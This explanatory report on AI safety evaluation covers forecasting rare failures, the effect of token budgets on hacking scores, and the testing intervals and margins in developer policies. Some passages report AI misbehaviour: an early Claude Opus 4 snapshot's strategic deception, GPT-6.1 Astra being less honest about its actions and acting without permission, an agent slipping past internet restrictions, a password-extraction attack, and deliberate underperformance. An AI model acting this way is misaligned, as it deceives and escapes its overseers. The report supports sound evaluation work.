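The error rises steadily with size among the Gemma models if the smallest is excluded, but the Qwen3 family doesn't show this pattern. Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that there is no general trend in either direction. Each factor comes from the deployment size at which that model's forecast did worst, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The test set of 44 prompts is also less than half the size of the smallest one that Jones and colleagues used, which may explain part of the error. Even so, a developer can't assume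 that a forecasting method that worked on one model will work equally well on a larger one.

Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the worst scores in the deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. This training could make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous, so they ignore any training signal that would raise a prompt's risk score. In one run without this safeguard, the highest chance of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

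In the main language-model experiment, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. Prompts optimised to extract the password made up 0.32% of each set, so a test set of 44 usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with the new method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, or the error itself by a factor of roughly eight. Directly training the model to keep the password reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, where a small network had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, the new method did no better than ordinary training (a factor of 14 against 15) until the researchers added a correction to the forecast.

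The method at first did much worse on the WildChat prompts because, although it improved the forecasts, it damaged the models so badly that most of their replies consisted of asterisks. A gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and its models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. Schwarzer and Niekum trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and they warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of real risk. Still, they have a reason to prefer forecasting to importance sampling, since deliberately producing many severe failures could be dangerous even in a test.

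Developers can also reduce the mismatch by replaying real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests this on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by having a new model continue conversations that users had with an earlier one. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half after release, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. A standard set of deliberately difficult prompts predicted it 54% of the time, close to chance. The replays also estimated the rate more accurately for six of nine categories of forbidden content.

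Replays can't include uses that people take up only because the new model is more capable. The rule of three also applies to replays, so a million replays without a failure would still be consistent with 30 failures in 10 million uses.

### Scores that rise with the token budget

Testers also limit how long a model may work on each task, in tokens, hours or turns (a turn is one action by the model and its result). The limits keep tests affordable, and they had little effect on results when models got stuck early. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found that this changed with models released from about November 2025. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget on hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget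 rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. If that trend continued, 200 million tokens would give about 41%, although the trend has to flatten before 100%.

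AISI's tests on a simulated company network called The Last Ones show how much of a model's ability a test limit can hide. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

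AISI later noted in *More compute, more capability* that no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported no completions. The success rates are also very uncertain because each model had only ten attempts. A result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on well-protected companies.

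The effect of a larger budget depends heavily on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They converted the usual limits into tokens, so 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro, a software-repair test, became about 16 million tokens. The last column of the table below divides each gain by the number of times the budget doubled.

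| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
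| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench scores rose little in total because the budget grew little. Per doubling of the budget, they rose nearly as much as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving when their tokens ran out. HealthBench scores barely changed even with 600 times the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

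McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help where a model can search, check its work and try again. That would explain the large gains in mathematics and hacking, and it means a token budget that is ample for medical questions may be far too small for a cyberattack.

### Newer models lose more to a fixed limit

Testing every model with the same token limit can also distort the trend in measured capability. AISI estimated time horizons at 80% success on hacking tasks. For the strongest models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the preceding year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

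The elicitation gap caused by the token limit has therefore grown from one release to the next, at least on these tasks. AISI's explanation is that the tokens a task requires rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. METR had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol.

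AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit for its published trend, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Without a limit, the best models succeed so often that the suite can't measure their horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Keeping the limit is reasonable for comparing models over time, but the results are a poor basis for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

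### Many attempts instead of one long one

Users can use the extra computing to make separate attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 5% of them has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 95% chance in sixty.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total token budget. With ten attempts, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. On FrontierMath it rose by only 3 points, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. The advantage of splitting the budget shrank in newer models on all five benchmarks, so testers who reuse the way of allocating tokens that worked best for an older model could underestimate its successor.

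Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds also assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. An attacker can easily see whether a break-in worked, but it is hard for a person to judge answers to a question beyond their own knowledge. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers within one attempt. This added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it didn't. Even the 9-point gain may be an overestimate, because they counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, including answers that the model later abandoned.

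### What a score at a fixed budget can claim

A score of 30% at 50 million tokens supports the claim that the model can do at least about that well with that budget, those tools and that scoring rule. To judge how much higher it might go, testers can look at the slope where the run stopped. McFadyen and colleagues calculate:

slope = [score at the limit − score at half the limit]/log₁₀ 2

The slope is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in tokens, and a slope below 1 is treated as a plateau. If a model scores 27% at 25 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, the slope is 3 divided by 0.30 (the base-10 logarithm of 2), or about 10 points, so the 30% is clearly a lower bound on what the model could score with more tokens.

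A plateau is harder to interpret because models can level off for different reasons. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest models in the comparison both levelled off before 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had apparently reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, while the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. Better tools or a different way of dividing the tokens could still raise either score.

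Recording how failed runs ended helps show whether more tokens might have changed the result. When models got no feedback on TerminalBench, about a third of runs used up all their tokens, so we don't know what they would have done with more. On FrontierMath, 94% of runs ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer, and more tokens would probably have changed little without a new approach.

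Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In a hypothetical example, $1 runs succeed 2% of the time, so each success costs $50. Runs at $5 succeed 25% of the time, or $20 per success, and runs at $20 succeed 40% of the time, or $50 per success. The $5 budget is the most economical, but a tester who stopped there would report 25% for a model that can reach 40%, and a determined attacker would pay for the $20 runs. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost only about $10. As tokens get cheaper, more people will be able to afford budgets larger than those in the original tests.

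## How often must a growing model be tested again, and with what margin?

A test result goes out of date as the developer continues training the model or starts on a larger one, so the developer needs a rule for when to test again. The evaluation interval is how much a model may grow, or how much time may pass, before the next test. The safety margin, which some developers call a buffer, is the distance between the capability threshold and the lower level at which a test triggers a warning. A developer must know the margin to judge whether the interval is short enough.

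### Why the interval and the margin depend on each other

Developers usually express both the testing interval and the margin as multiples of effective compute. Suppose a model would cross a capability threshold at 600 units of effective compute, and every model with at least 100 units is sure to trigger the developer's early-warning test. The margin is then 6x.

In the worst case, the developer tests the model just before it can pass the warning test. It fails at 99 units, and training continues. If the developer tests again after a 6x increase, the model has 594 units, so it passes the warning test while still below the threshold. If the developer waits for an 8x increase, the model has 792 units and has crossed the threshold without any warning. In general, a model can overshoot the threshold by a factor of up to the interval divided by the margin, so the interval must be no larger than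 the margin.

Equal numbers leave no time for the testing itself. If effective compute grows by a factor g while testers work, the condition becomes:

interval × g ≤ margin

With a 4x interval and a 6x margin, the model can grow by another 1.5x during testing before it reaches the threshold.

The argument also assumes that every model within the margin will pass the warning test. If an ability appears abruptly, or the testers elicit it badly, a model could fail the test at 300 units as well as at 99. Developers therefore need warning tests made of easier tasks, and some evidence that models learn those tasks well before they learn the dangerous ones.

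### The first published rules

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) committed the company to testing its models after every 4x increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The company aimed for a 6x margin, larger than the 4x interval, so that training could safely continue during the tests. If the tests triggered a warning before the required security measures were ready, the company would pause training.

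A margin of this kind has to come from the difficulty of the tests. To test whether a model could act autonomously, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would take a human expert about two to eight hours, such as planting a backdoor in an open language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half of the tasks triggered the alarm. The first rule is lenient, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts has about an even chance of passing. But the company published no calculation connecting these pass marks to a 6x margin, so the true margin could have been 2x or 20x.

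Google's 2024 framework set a longer interval, aiming to test after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google planned warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a threshold. The interval equals the margin, as in the 594-unit case, so the scheme works only if the developer pauses training during the tests or finishes them very quickly.

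Google roughly equates a 6x increase in effective compute with a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. That range fits a developer increasing training data in proportion to model size, which makes compute grow with the square of the size. Using 6x the compute then gives a model √6, or about 2.4, times as large. If better algorithms supply 1.5x of the 6x, the remaining 4x gives a model twice as large.

Other companies tie testing to events. The second version of OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, along with changes such as letting users fine-tune an existing model. Amazon retests deployed models before major updates that could meaningfully improve their capabilities. Magic, which builds coding models, tests for dangerous capabilities when a model exceeds set benchmark scores, and commits to halting development if those tests aren't ready by then. METR found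 that nine of the twelve company policies it compared, including that of the South Korean company Naver, address when or how often to test.

### Two clocks that run at once

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) keeps the 4x interval but extends the time limit from three months to six. Anthropic explained that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. The policy also no longer includes the 6x margin, because Anthropic considered the science of evaluation too immature to support a precise figure.

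Instead of using a fixed margin, the company had to make the case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold before the next round of tests, "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This is a more cautious way to assign the burden of proof, though the forecasts that support the case are informal.

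A policy with one limit on compute and another on time has a weakness when a model approaches both limits together. Pretraining may improve by almost 4x while almost six months of better fine-tuning and tools accumulate, without triggering a test. In a footnote, Anthropic informally estimates that post-training improvements are worth about 3x in effective compute a year. At that rate, three months are worth 1.3x and six months 1.7x, which gives the following worst cases:

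| Rule | Largest growth from compute | Largest growth from post-training | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | 1.3x | 5.3x |
| Google, 2024 | 6x | 1.3x | 7.9x |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4x | 1.7x | 6.9x |

Only Anthropic's 2023 rule keeps the combined growth below 6x. Google's rule would be safe if its tests provided a margin of 6x and three months combined, but its framework calls for only one or the other. Anthropic's 2025 rule could allow growth beyond the 6x margin, which the company had already dropped. The 3x estimate is rough, and a lower figure would make all three rules look better.

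### What the intervals mean in months

If effective compute grows by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to grow by a factor of k is:

months = 12 × ln k / ln r

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve 3x in a year, for a combined 9x. The 2025 version estimates about 35x a year, based on the growth of frontier models from 2018 to 2024. This combines 4.2x for training compute, 2.8x for algorithms and 3x for post-training. The table also includes a hypothetical pace of 30x, from 5x more compute and 6x better algorithms.

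| Growth per year | What it includes | Time to 4x | Time to 6x | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | 3x compute, 3x algorithms | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 3.0x |
| 12x | 4.2x compute, 2.8x algorithms | 6.7 | 8.7 | 3.4x |
| 30x | 5x compute, 6x algorithms | 4.9 | 6.3 | 5.5x |
| 35x | 4.2x compute, 2.8x algorithms, 3x post-training | 4.7 | 6.0 | 5.9x |
| 81x | Two years of the 9x pace in one year | 3.8 | 4.9 | 9.0x |

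The algorithmic figure is the hardest to estimate. With compute growing at 4.2x, raising the algorithmic figure from 2.8x to 6x shortens the time to a 4x increase from 6.7 months to 5.2.

At every pace in the table, a model takes more than three months to grow by 4x, so a developer that tests every three months would seldom reach the compute limit if growth were steady. With a six-month limit, a model growing 9x or 12x a year would be due for testing before it grew by 4x, while one growing 30x a year would reach 4x first.

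Growth isn't steady, however, because most of it happens during large training runs. Suppose a developer's last model just failed the warning test, which leaves it 6x below the threshold, and the next one will reach ten times its effective compute in a 100-day run at constant speed. The new model matches the old one on day 10 and reaches 4x its effective compute on day 40, when the developer starts testing. It crosses the threshold on day 60, but a test that takes 20 business days, which the European Commission's code describes as appropriate, doesn't end until day 68.

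At the average pace, the same test would use up little of the margin, since 28 days of growth at 35x a year amount to only 1.3x. During a fast run, the developer has to pause training, finish the test sooner or start it earlier. The example treats a half-trained model as equal to a finished one with the same compute, which may make the test look more reliable than it is. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that a model in mid-training may lack fine-tuning that would bring out its abilities, so a test on day 40 could also underestimate it.

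### How developers measure effective compute

A developer can count the FLOP in a training run but has to estimate its effective compute. To do this, the developer fits a scaling law to a series of models trained with an older method, then calculates how much compute that method would have needed to match the new model.

Under the invented scaling law from earlier, with an irreducible loss of 1.50, a model trained with 1,000 units of compute has a loss of 1.855. A new model trained with 2,000 units reaches 1.788. The old method would have needed about 4,000 units to reach that loss, so the new model has about 4x the effective compute of the first. More compute contributes a factor of 2, and better methods contribute another factor of about 2.

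Loss falls by only 0.067 over the whole 4x interval. If the fitted curve is off by 0.01, which is close to the average error of the most accurate loss formula described earlier, the estimate could be anywhere from 3.2x to 5.1x. A developer who plans to test at 4x might really be testing at 5x, which uses up most of the room for growth that a 6x margin leaves during testing.

The answer also depends on what the loss measures. Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of data relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question. An average can hide fast growth in one subject. If a new model improves by 2x on science and 7x on coding, an equally weighted geometric mean gives 3.7x, so no test is due even though the coding gain exceeds a 6x margin.

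Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect most post-training gains. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted better fine-tuning as part of effective compute but proposed tracking effective compute through measures such as test-set loss, which better tools and prompts don't change. By 2025 the company was tracking post-training improvements by calendar time because it had no metric for them. But these improvements arrive unevenly. Many of the techniques surveyed earlier were worth more than a 5x increase in training compute, so a single new one could use up most of a 6x margin soon after a test.

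Larger inference budgets cause a similar problem, because neither the compute limit nor the time limit requires an earlier test when users spend more on each task. The 2023 policy partly allowed for this with a test budget of about $1,000 per attempt, which testers were to raise for known improvements not yet in use. That helps when the test is run, but users may spend far more on each task before the next test is due.

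### Is there evidence for 4x?

Anthropic did not explain in 2023 why it chose to test every 4x, but it suggested that more dangerous capability levels might call for testing every 2x. Over a thousandfold increase in effective compute, a developer would test about ten times at 2x intervals, five times at 4x and four times at 6x.

The benefit of the extra tests is harder to estimate. To justify a testing interval, a developer needs to know how fast the dangerous ability improves with compute, and an estimate based on measured scores can be wrong. In the report's running example, ten times more compute raises the measured score from 30% to 50%, while real ability rises from 40% to 65%. If both rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, real ability reaches the 60% capability threshold at 6.3 times the smaller model's compute.

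Suppose the developer wants a 6x margin but knows only the measured trend of 20 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a 6x increase adds 20 × log₁₀ 6, or about 16 points, so the developer sets the alarm at 44%. The measured score reaches 44% at 5.3 times the smaller model's compute, when the model is only 1.2x short of the threshold instead of the intended 6x.

Testing at every 4x increase doesn't prevent the overshoot. The smaller model scores 30% and the model at 4x scores 42%, both below the alarm level. The model then crosses the threshold long before the next test, at 16x. For a true 6x margin, the developer would have to set the alarm at about 30%, half the threshold score.

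Published forecasts offer only weak support for a 4x testing interval. Researchers have predicted loss and some test scores much further ahead than that. But for abilities that appear abruptly, the fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues worked at most 1.9 to 4.3 times ahead, depending on the test. This suggests that 4x is near the limit for some abilities and too long for others, though the evidence comes from four ordinary benchmarks and one family of models. A developer could set a separate interval for each dangerous ability, based on back-tests with its own models, but none of the published rules does this.

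### From fixed numbers to judgement

Under version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, Google assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. A later version gets another full assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if Google believes the increase could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. To decide whether a full assessment is needed, Google runs lighter checks on various checkpoints after a round of post-training. The process doesn't specify a multiple of compute or a number of months after which a model must be tested again.

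The margin is now a set of "alert thresholds", which Google sets "marginally earlier" than its critical capability levels. They are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the thresholds. This approach still sets the interval and margin together, and a developer using it well could respond faster than one bound to a 6x interval.

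Google may also change an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but a developer under commercial pressure would also be tempted to do it. Anthropic's 2023 policy covered the same situation, but it required the company to find that its margin was larger than 6x, build new tests and update the public policy before resuming training.

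Anthropic made a similar change in its 2026 policy. Under version 3.4, in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. If it concludes that an internal model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already analysed, it has 30 days to publish the analysis. In 2025, "notably more capable" meant 4x in effective compute or six months of improvements, but the new phrase has no numerical definition.

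When Anthropic announced the rewritten policy in February, it explained that it had found its capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company couldn't establish whether they had passed it. In biology, models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also left the matter unclear, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

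At the calendar table's rate of 35x a year, effective compute grows 5.9x during a six-month trial, so the result is out of date by almost the whole 6x margin when the trial ends. At 9x a year, it is out of date by 3x. Testing more often can't solve this if the most informative test takes longer than the interval between tests.

Anthropic's argument explains why it gave up a precise margin, but it is a weaker reason to give up a numerical trigger for testing. A company can be unsure how far a model is from a threshold and still commit to testing again after every 4x increase in effective compute. The trigger doesn't have to be exactly right to prevent long gaps between tests, and an auditor can check whether the company followed it. To check a rule based on "significantly more capable", the auditor has to second-guess the company's judgement about its own model.

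The fixed rules were also hard to check, because companies rarely publish effective compute and outsiders couldn't verify that a test took place at 4x. A number without evidence behind it may also give false reassurance, as the 44% alarm did in the running example. Risk Reports give the public more to examine than an unpublished compute log, and Anthropic requires outside review of some of them. The main objection to relying on judgement is that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, as Anthropic acknowledges.

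If a test raised an alarm, Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to pause training until the safeguards were ready. In its 2026 policy, the firm commitments to delay development depend largely on what competitors are doing, although Anthropic says it may pause in other cases. A wide margin protects the public only if the company uses the extra time to prepare or stops when that time runs out.

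### What the European code requires

METR also quotes other duties from the European Commission's code of practice. Developers who sign the code must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Their tests must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and weak elicitation reduces the safety margin. They may develop, release or use a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable. If they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before proceeding.

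This last duty works like a margin, since the developer has to respond before the model crosses the threshold. But the quoted text doesn't define how long "soon" is. A model at half the threshold would reach it in 3.8 months if it grew 9x a year, and in 2.3 months at 35x. A developer therefore needs to estimate its own growth rate to know whether the duty already applies.

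## How can the remaining error be bounded before the larger model is released?

A developer that has tested one model and plans a larger one can set an upper bound on the error, though it can't know the error itself in advance. To calculate the bound, it uses cautious guesses for the two terms of the first section's formula, growth and the elicitation gap.

### A simple upper bound

The formula below is an invention for this explanation, and nobody has back-tested it:

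U = M(s₁) + A + b·log₁₀(s₂/s₁)

U is the highest ability the developer should expect in the larger model. M(s₁) is the tested model's score, and A is an allowance for the elicitation gap. b is the steepest plausible slope, in points per tenfold increase in effective compute, and s₂/s₁ is the larger model's effective compute divided by the tested model's.

Suppose the tested model scores 20%, A is 10 points, b is 15 points, and the larger model has four times the compute. The base-10 logarithm of 4 is 0.60, so the bound is 20 + 10 + (15 × 0.60) = 39%. If b is 60 points, the bound is 20 + 10 + (60 × 0.60) = 66%. With a capability threshold of 60%, the developer could release the larger model in the first case but not in the second, even though the test result is the same. The last column below shows how far the developer could scale up before the bound reaches 60%.

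| Steepest plausible slope | Bound at 4x compute | Scale-up at which the bound reaches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points per tenfold | 39% | 100x |
| 30 | 48% | 10x |
| 60 | 66% | 3.2x |
| 100 | 90% | 2x |

The developer can also start from the threshold and calculate the slope that would reach it. At 4x, that slope is 50 points, so the developer has to argue that real ability won't rise faster than that. Colleagues can dispute this claim more easily than a forecast score.

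The first term assumes that the score is accurate for the tested model and that the test measures the ability behind the threshold. If the 20% comes from 100 questions, the model's true rate could be as high as 29%, so a careful developer would start from that figure. The score will also be too low if testers mark refusals as wrong answers. The bound is useless if the tested model already scores 100%, because a larger model can't score any higher.

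The allowance assumes that testers came within 10 points of what users could get out of the model, which they can seldom prove. A new tool, deliberate underperformance or a larger token budget could each make that assumption false. In the AI Security Institute's hacking example, a larger budget alone added 25 points.

The slope is the weakest term. It refers to real ability, and the measured slope is too shallow whenever the elicitation gap widens with scale. It also changes along the curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe scores with an S-shaped formula:

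score = σ(α(C − D))

C is a model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets the steepness, and σ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The curve's slope at a score p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a score of 50%, where the curve is steepest, but only about 0.02 at a score of 2%. A developer who measures a slope of 5 points per tenfold increase in scale at a score of 2% should allow for a slope of about 64 points per tenfold increase later on the same curve. If the slope is measured at a score of 20%, the steepest part is only about 1.6 times as steep.

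This adjustment assumes that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and that the ability doesn't appear more abruptly than an S-curve allows. Ho and colleagues point out that forecasting is especially hard before the steep part of the curve, and they suspect their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which few models do well on. Still, a bound based on the steepest slope isn't excessively cautious. If the steepest slope is 60 points per tenfold increase in compute and real ability starts at 30%, an S-curve gives about 65% after a fourfold increase, close to the bound of 66%.

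The scale ratio is accurate only if effective compute captures everything that makes the larger model more capable, and the usual estimates miss most post-training gains. If the ratio turns out to be 5x instead of the planned 4x, the bound rises by about 6 points when the slope is 60 points per tenfold increase in effective compute.

### Testing checkpoints during training

A developer that doesn't trust its slope can test more often, so that it extrapolates less far each time. If it tests the model after every 1.5x increase instead of every 4x, the growth term at a slope of 60 points falls from 36 points to 11, and the bound falls from 66% to 41%. METR found that company policies typically call for tests during training as well as before and after deployment.

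Testing an unfinished checkpoint of the larger model shortens the extrapolation but requires a larger allowance for error, because the checkpoint lacks the post-training that brings out its abilities. Nobody knows how much larger the allowance should be, since developers seldom publish results from the same test on an early and a final version. The AI Security Institute's results for two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview come close to such a comparison. The later checkpoint completed the simulated network attack more often, but with ten attempts each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

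Early checkpoints can also look worse than the final model. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that Apollo Research saw so much strategic deception in an early snapshot that it advised against releasing that snapshot. Anthropic attributed much of this to the snapshot's readiness to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, a tendency that later training reduced. Treating the early result as an upper limit on misbehaviour would have been safe in that case, but a later version can be worse.

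OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, called GPT-6 Astra the company's most aligned model to date. Four weeks later OpenAI cancelled the release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal interview that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the successor did worse than Astra on alignment tests. It was less honest about its actions and pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission. The upper bound has no term for tendencies, so it can't cover this problem, which OpenAI caught by testing the successor itself.

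A developer can also use small training runs to check whether a large one is safe to start. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it was holding its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models again, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The September pause may not have involved the same run, but the earlier checks had not found every gap.

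### Precursor skills and forecasts of the date

When a dangerous ability is so far beyond a model that it scores zero on every test, the slope is also zero and the resulting bound is too low to be useful. Testers then look for a precursor, an easier skill that a model would need before it could do the dangerous thing. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers behind the frontier, sets two conditions for this approach. A model that can't do the precursor task must very likely lack the dangerous ability, and the model must fail the task even after testers make the kind of effort an attacker with full access might make, including fine-tuning it on harmful tasks.

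A made-up example shows how much depends on the second condition. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has the dangerous ability. A model with the ability fails the precursor test 5% of the time, because of imperfect elicitation, and a model without it fails 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to:

(0.2 × 0.05)/(0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 2%

If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability rises only from 20% to 37%, because many harmless models pass too. With careless elicitation, a model with the ability might fail 40% of the time, so a failure would lower the chance only from 20% to 14%.

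In 2024, Phuong and other researchers at Google DeepMind tested the Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion, hacking, spreading without human help and reasoning about themselves. They split long tasks into milestones so that a model could earn partial credit, and asked professional forecasters when future models would succeed. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous abilities.

Precursor tests soon stop being useful. METR's template lists 2024 reference scores of 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 79% for human experts on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures. Once models match experts on a precursor, a pass no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and testers need a harder precursor that is still easier than the real task. Anthropic had this problem with its quick biology tests.

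Forecasts of when models will reach a threshold have wide errors. Ho and colleagues placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale and found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year. They extended this trend three years and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that range is about twelve times the bottom, a gap of more than a year of progress at their rate of growth. They call the forecast naive because it does not account for whatever is driving the trend.

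A general scale also doesn't capture specialisation. On the software test SWE-bench Verified, the same fit overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's score and underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's. A developer that has trained heavily on code would therefore tend to underestimate its next model's coding ability, and perhaps its hacking ability. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning forecasts cover one ability at a time, but only a short way ahead.

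### Treating a threshold as reached

When the bound lies above the threshold and no practical test can lower it, the developer can act as though the model has crossed it. Under METR's template, a company that can't find reasonably strong evidence that its model lacks a dangerous ability must add the safeguards for that ability, or halt development and deployment until it can.

Suppose that unnecessary safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit, and that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 50. Applying safeguards early then has the lower expected loss whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 2%. Real losses are hard to quantify, but a developer doesn't need a precise bound on the error to see that 2% is a low threshold.

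OpenAI follows this approach in cybersecurity, planning and evaluating "as though each new model" could reach High, the level below Critical. High means a model can either develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems or give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to get this rating in cybersecurity, in February 2026, and OpenAI applied it as a precaution.

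OpenAI applied the same approach one level higher with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given a high-level goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security controls and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including training and evaluation.

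Because training might have inflated Astra's perfect ExploitBench score, OpenAI built a replacement from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that became public more recently. Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions with experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement.

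The precaution was right in this case, and waiting for certainty would have left a model with the ability under weaker controls for 25 days. But this is one case, and the earlier High ratings are harder to score because a precautionary rating doesn't show whether the model had the ability.

OpenAI's August conclusion rested on evaluations of Astra itself from the previous few days. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, so it needed to know about the ability before Astra acquired it. Testing the finished or nearly finished model is too late for that. Only a bound based on a smaller model or an earlier checkpoint could have given the warning. A precautionary rating also cannot give advance notice of the next level up, and OpenAI's models went from the first High rating to Critical in about seven months.

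### Limited release with retesting

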